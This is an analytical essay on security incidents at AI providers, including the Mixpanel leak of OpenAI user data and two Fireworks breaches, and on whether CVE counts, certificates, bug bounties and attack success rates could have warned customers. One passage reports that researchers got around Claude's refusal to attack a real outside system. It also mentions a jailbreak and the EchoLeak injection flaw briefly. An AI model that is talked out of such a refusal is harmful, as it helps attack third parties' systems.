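Mixpanel is an analytics company whose software recorded how people used platform.openai.com, the web console for OpenAI's API. Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* says the company detected a text-message phishing campaign on 8 November 2025. The attacker got into part of Mixpanel's systems and exported a set of customer data. Mixpanel gave OpenAI a copy of the data on 25 November, and OpenAI told the public the next day.

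According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the data included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers, but no prompts, answers, passwords or API keys. OpenAI stressed that this "was not a breach of OpenAI's systems", and stopped using Mixpanel. It first said the incident affected API users, then clarified on 19 December that it also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users.

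The attack on Mixpanel, one of OpenAI's suppliers, used a text message sent to Mixpanel's staff, which no measure of OpenAI's own security could have detected. The most relevant document would have been a list of OpenAI's suppliers and the data each one held, but it would have shown only what an attacker could get from Mixpanel, not whether Mixpanel was more likely to be attacked than the other suppliers.

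### Two breaches at Fireworks

Fireworks AI runs open-weight models for other companies and has more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two break-ins. On 6 October 2026 the company discovered that a criminal group had taken account and billing information and secrets such as access keys. On 23 October criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and a day later someone reached those machines through the provider and took more customer data.

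The losses spread to Fireworks' customers and to their own users:

- Uber lost drivers' licence details. Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026) gives a total of at least 7,870 people in the notices filed in three US states.
- Cursor had given Fireworks a key that opened a store of records from its coding agent. Passwords and keys in those records then let someone tamper with a software extension that Cursor distributed, according to David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*.
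- Notion, which makes workplace software, lost transcripts of customers' chats with its AI assistant. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) puts the share of affected workspaces below 1%.

Uber's case shows why such theft is hard to spot. The attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials, and Uber's alerts never went off.

A customer who relied on Fireworks' promise of zero data retention could have misjudged the risk. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) summarises the company's bulletin of 9 November, in which Fireworks said that its service for running models keeps no prompts or answers by default and that it had no evidence that anyone had stolen them from that traffic. But Notion had also used Fireworks to classify its users' chats, and the stolen data included the transcripts for that feature. The promise may have been accurate for one part of the service while another part stored similar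 text.

Notion's case also shows how long it can take to learn what a break-in exposed. Fireworks first contacted Notion on 2 November, 27 days after discovering the first break-in. That notice concerned a dataset that turned out to contain only artificial test data. Four days later, Fireworks warned that data from Notion's customers might be involved, and Notion began telling the affected customers on 9 November.

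### The readings side by side

The table uses only information that was public before each incident. A *warning* is a reading that gave reason to expect this kind of incident. *Silence* means the measure could not detect the weakness. *False comfort* is a good reading that a customer could reasonably have assumed covered the weakness. *Unknown* means public sources are not enough to reconstruct the reading.

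| Measure | DeepSeek, January 2025 | OpenAI and Mixpanel, November 2025 | OpenAI, July 2026 | Fireworks, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE count | Silence | Silence | Silence | Silence |
| Disclosure policy | Unknown | Silence | False comfort | Unknown |
| Exploitation data | Silence | Silence | Weak warning | Weak warning before the first breach, stronger before the second |
| Attack success rate | Silence | Silence | Silence | Silence |
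| Certificates | Unknown | Probably false comfort | False comfort | Unknown |
| Outside rating | Unknown, possibly a warning | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Eight of the 24 readings are unknown, including all four outside ratings. Rating firms keep old scores, so a researcher with access could probably fill in that row.

The CVE row shows nothing because open databases, phishing messages and stolen passwords don't normally get CVE identifiers, and the one relevant record was for libheif. The attack success rates gave no warning because none of these attackers needed to make the provider's model misbehave. The only model safeguards known to have played a part were Anthropic's, in the July 2026 case, where Claude at first refused to attack a real outside system and the researchers got around the refusal. A high jailbreak score for Anthropic's models might therefore have mattered to everyone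 other than Anthropic, but one for OpenAI's models would have been irrelevant.

OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report covers the year to 30 June 2026, so its audit period ended 25 days before the intrusion. The auditor had probably not finished the report by then, so customers would have had to rely on the previous one. The excessive permissions may have existed throughout the audit period, but outsiders don't know when they began. The badge that customers could see did not change between the day before the intrusion and the day after.

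### Earlier incidents as a warning

The two weak warnings in the exploitation row come from earlier incidents, not from catalogues of exploited flaws. The libheif flaw had a CVE record, so it probably had an EPSS score too, but none of the published accounts gives that score or mentions earlier attacks on the flaw.

OpenAI had disclosed two supplier incidents that spring. *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) describes the first. On 31 March attackers inserted malicious code into Axios, a widely used programming library, and one of OpenAI's automated processes downloaded the compromised version. That process had access to the certificate that identifies OpenAI's Mac applications as genuine. OpenAI concluded that the attackers probably hadn't obtained the certificate, but it replaced the certificate anyway. It gave the root cause as a misconfiguration that let the process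 accept whatever version of a tool was current and use new packages before they had reached a minimum age.

The company then sped up the introduction of controls against such attacks, but had not finished by May, when a similar attack through a library called TanStack reached two employees' devices that did not yet have the new settings. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), those settings would have prevented the download. The attackers stole a limited amount of credential material from internal code repositories. OpenAI found no evidence that attackers had reached customers' data in either incident.

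The May incident counts as a repeat of the April disclosure under Meneely's measure of how often a project repeats its mistakes. The April, May and Mixpanel incidents all involved suppliers and occurred in the eight months or so before Hacktron's intrusion, which also began in a supplier's software. A customer who had noticed the pattern would have had some reason to expect another supplier incident.

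The pattern is less informative than it looks, however. The Axios and TanStack attacks hit many companies at once, so they reflect weaknesses in the software industry as much as in OpenAI. They affected OpenAI in the spring because it accepted new software too soon, whereas the libheif problem arose because Debian and Discourse were too slow to adopt a fix. A rule that delays new packages helps against the first problem but can make the second worse. Marking OpenAI down for its detailed accounts of both incidents would also favour providers that disclose less.

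Fireworks gave the clearest warning of the four cases when it published its first bulletin on 9 October, 14 days before criminals attacked its cloud provider. Customers who removed their data that week would have had less data at risk in the second breach. But the bulletin was also partly reassuring, because the company had not yet seen any sign that account or model data had leaked.

Before the first breach, Fireworks' customers had only general evidence that criminals steal and resell access to AI models, such as Microsoft's lawsuit of December 2024. Better figures came on 3 November, when *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reported that victims had incurred bills of more than $100,000 in a day. The article appeared too late to count as a warning sign for October.

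### Choosing cases by their outcome

All four cases are here because something went wrong, so they can't show how often an incident follows a given reading. Suppose four of 64 providers have a breach in a year, and three of the four had a certificate:

| | Breached | Not breached | Share breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 3 | 54 | 5.3% |
| Not certified | 1 | 6 | 14.3% |

Certified providers had just over a third of the risk of other providers. Someone who studied only the four breaches might miss this and conclude that certificates are worthless, because three of the four involved false comfort. The "false comfort" entries for OpenAI's certificates show that a certified company can have these incidents, but they don't show that certificates fail to reduce risk.

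Comparing each case with providers that had similar readings and no such incident would fix this, but only rough comparisons are possible. OpenAI and Anthropic look similar on certificates, bounties and CVE counts for their APIs. Three of the events described here, counting the two from the spring, reached OpenAI's own systems, and none was a breach of Anthropic's. Nobody could have used those measures to tell the two companies apart. But Anthropic may have had incidents too, and Hacktron's account doesn't show whether its researchers tried as hard to breach Anthropic.

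Mixpanel's customers provide a larger comparison group. Mixpanel says it has more than 11,000 corporate customers (Jungco, 2025, *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach*) and that the attack affected a limited number of them. The affected companies probably differed from the rest mainly in that the attacker happened to reach their data. If so, no measure of the customers' own security would have predicted which of them were affected.

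The users of libheif form a third group. Hacktron found the library in Slack, Meta, GitHub Enterprise and several common web frameworks. Many companies therefore had a similar weakness in their image handling, but at OpenAI it gave access to employees' accounts because of the login flaw. A count of vulnerable libraries would have scored OpenAI the same as companies where the weakness might have done much less damage.

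Comparisons like these also assume that no known incident means no incident, which is doubtful. In Hacktron's wider campaign, the researchers uploaded thousands of images and repeatedly crashed the software that processed them. As far as they know, only Shopify noticed. *2023 OpenAI hack revealed* (Hollingworth, 2024) describes how a hacker got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum in early 2023. OpenAI told its staff that April, but the public learned of it only in July 2024. A study of 2023 incidents that stopped collecting data at the end of June 2024 would have missed the break-in.

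Incident counts can also be too high. The University of Oxford's *Guidance on recently reported alleged OpenAI data breach* quotes OpenAI's response to someone who claimed to have obtained credentials for its users' accounts. OpenAI said it had seen no evidence connecting the claim to a compromise of its systems. A tester who counted breaches from headlines would have included this one, though it may never have happened.

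The attention a company gets also affects which cases become public. Wiz examined DeepSeek because the company was suddenly famous, and Hacktron set out to study leading AI companies. An obscure provider could leave a database open for a year without anyone writing about it.

The number of incidents depends on the definition. If a serious incident is a confirmed intrusion that exposes other customers' prompts, files or keys, Fireworks clearly qualifies. DeepSeek is arguable, because the only party known to have gained access was a security company that reported the problem. The Mixpanel data included no prompts, files or keys, and Hacktron's researchers entered employees' accounts, not customers'. A tester using that definition might therefore count one incident or two. A tester who counted each company that lost data would count the Fireworks intrusion alone as four.

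### Were the measures meant to catch these flaws?

Attack success rates and CVE counts were never designed to catch a supplier's mistake or a badly configured login. Nobody should expect a jailbreak test to reveal an open database, for example. It is therefore a mistake to treat either figure as a measure of the whole service's security.

The defence that an incident fell outside what a measure covers is much weaker for certificates. SOC 2's criteria require a company to control access to its systems and manage vendor risks, and ISO/IEC 27001 also has controls for suppliers. An auditor who tests a sample can still miss one login token with too many permissions because it is hard to find, but the token is within the audit's scope. The defence is even weaker for outside ratings, since rating firms advertise them as predictors of breaches in general.

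The reply also does not cover the flaw that mattered most in July 2026. Trent points out that, of the two defects, only the login flaw belonged to OpenAI. The payment shows that this flaw was within the scope of OpenAI's bounty. According to Hacktron, any other service that used OpenAI's login could have been the way in. Fixing Discourse alone would have left the larger problem in place.

A better defence of the measures is that the incidents they prevent never become cases. If a researcher reports a flaw in a provider's gateway and the provider repairs it the same day, no customer loses anything and nobody writes a post-mortem. The remaining incidents will tend to come from places the measures don't cover, such as suppliers and excluded websites, even if the measures work very well elsewhere. So the number of supplier and login failures among these cases doesn't show that bounties and audits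 are useless. Only providers' records of the flaws they fixed and the attacks they stopped could show how much the measures prevented.

The choice of cases also matters here, because all four concern data or accounts. Attack success rates would at least have been relevant if the cases had included the jailbreak that led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. EchoLeak, the injection flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, would have added a case with its own identifier, although Microsoft assigned it only after someone had found the flaw.

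A measure that did what it was designed to do is little comfort to a customer whose main worry is stolen data. That customer could ask a provider which suppliers hold the customer's data, which outside services accept the provider's logins, and what those logins can open. OpenAI's next SOC 2 report may also provide a small test of the certificate. If the report covers July 2026, customers can check whether the auditor recorded an exception for the login flaw. An unqualified report that doesn't mention the flaw would suggest that the audit can miss this kind of failure even after it becomes public.
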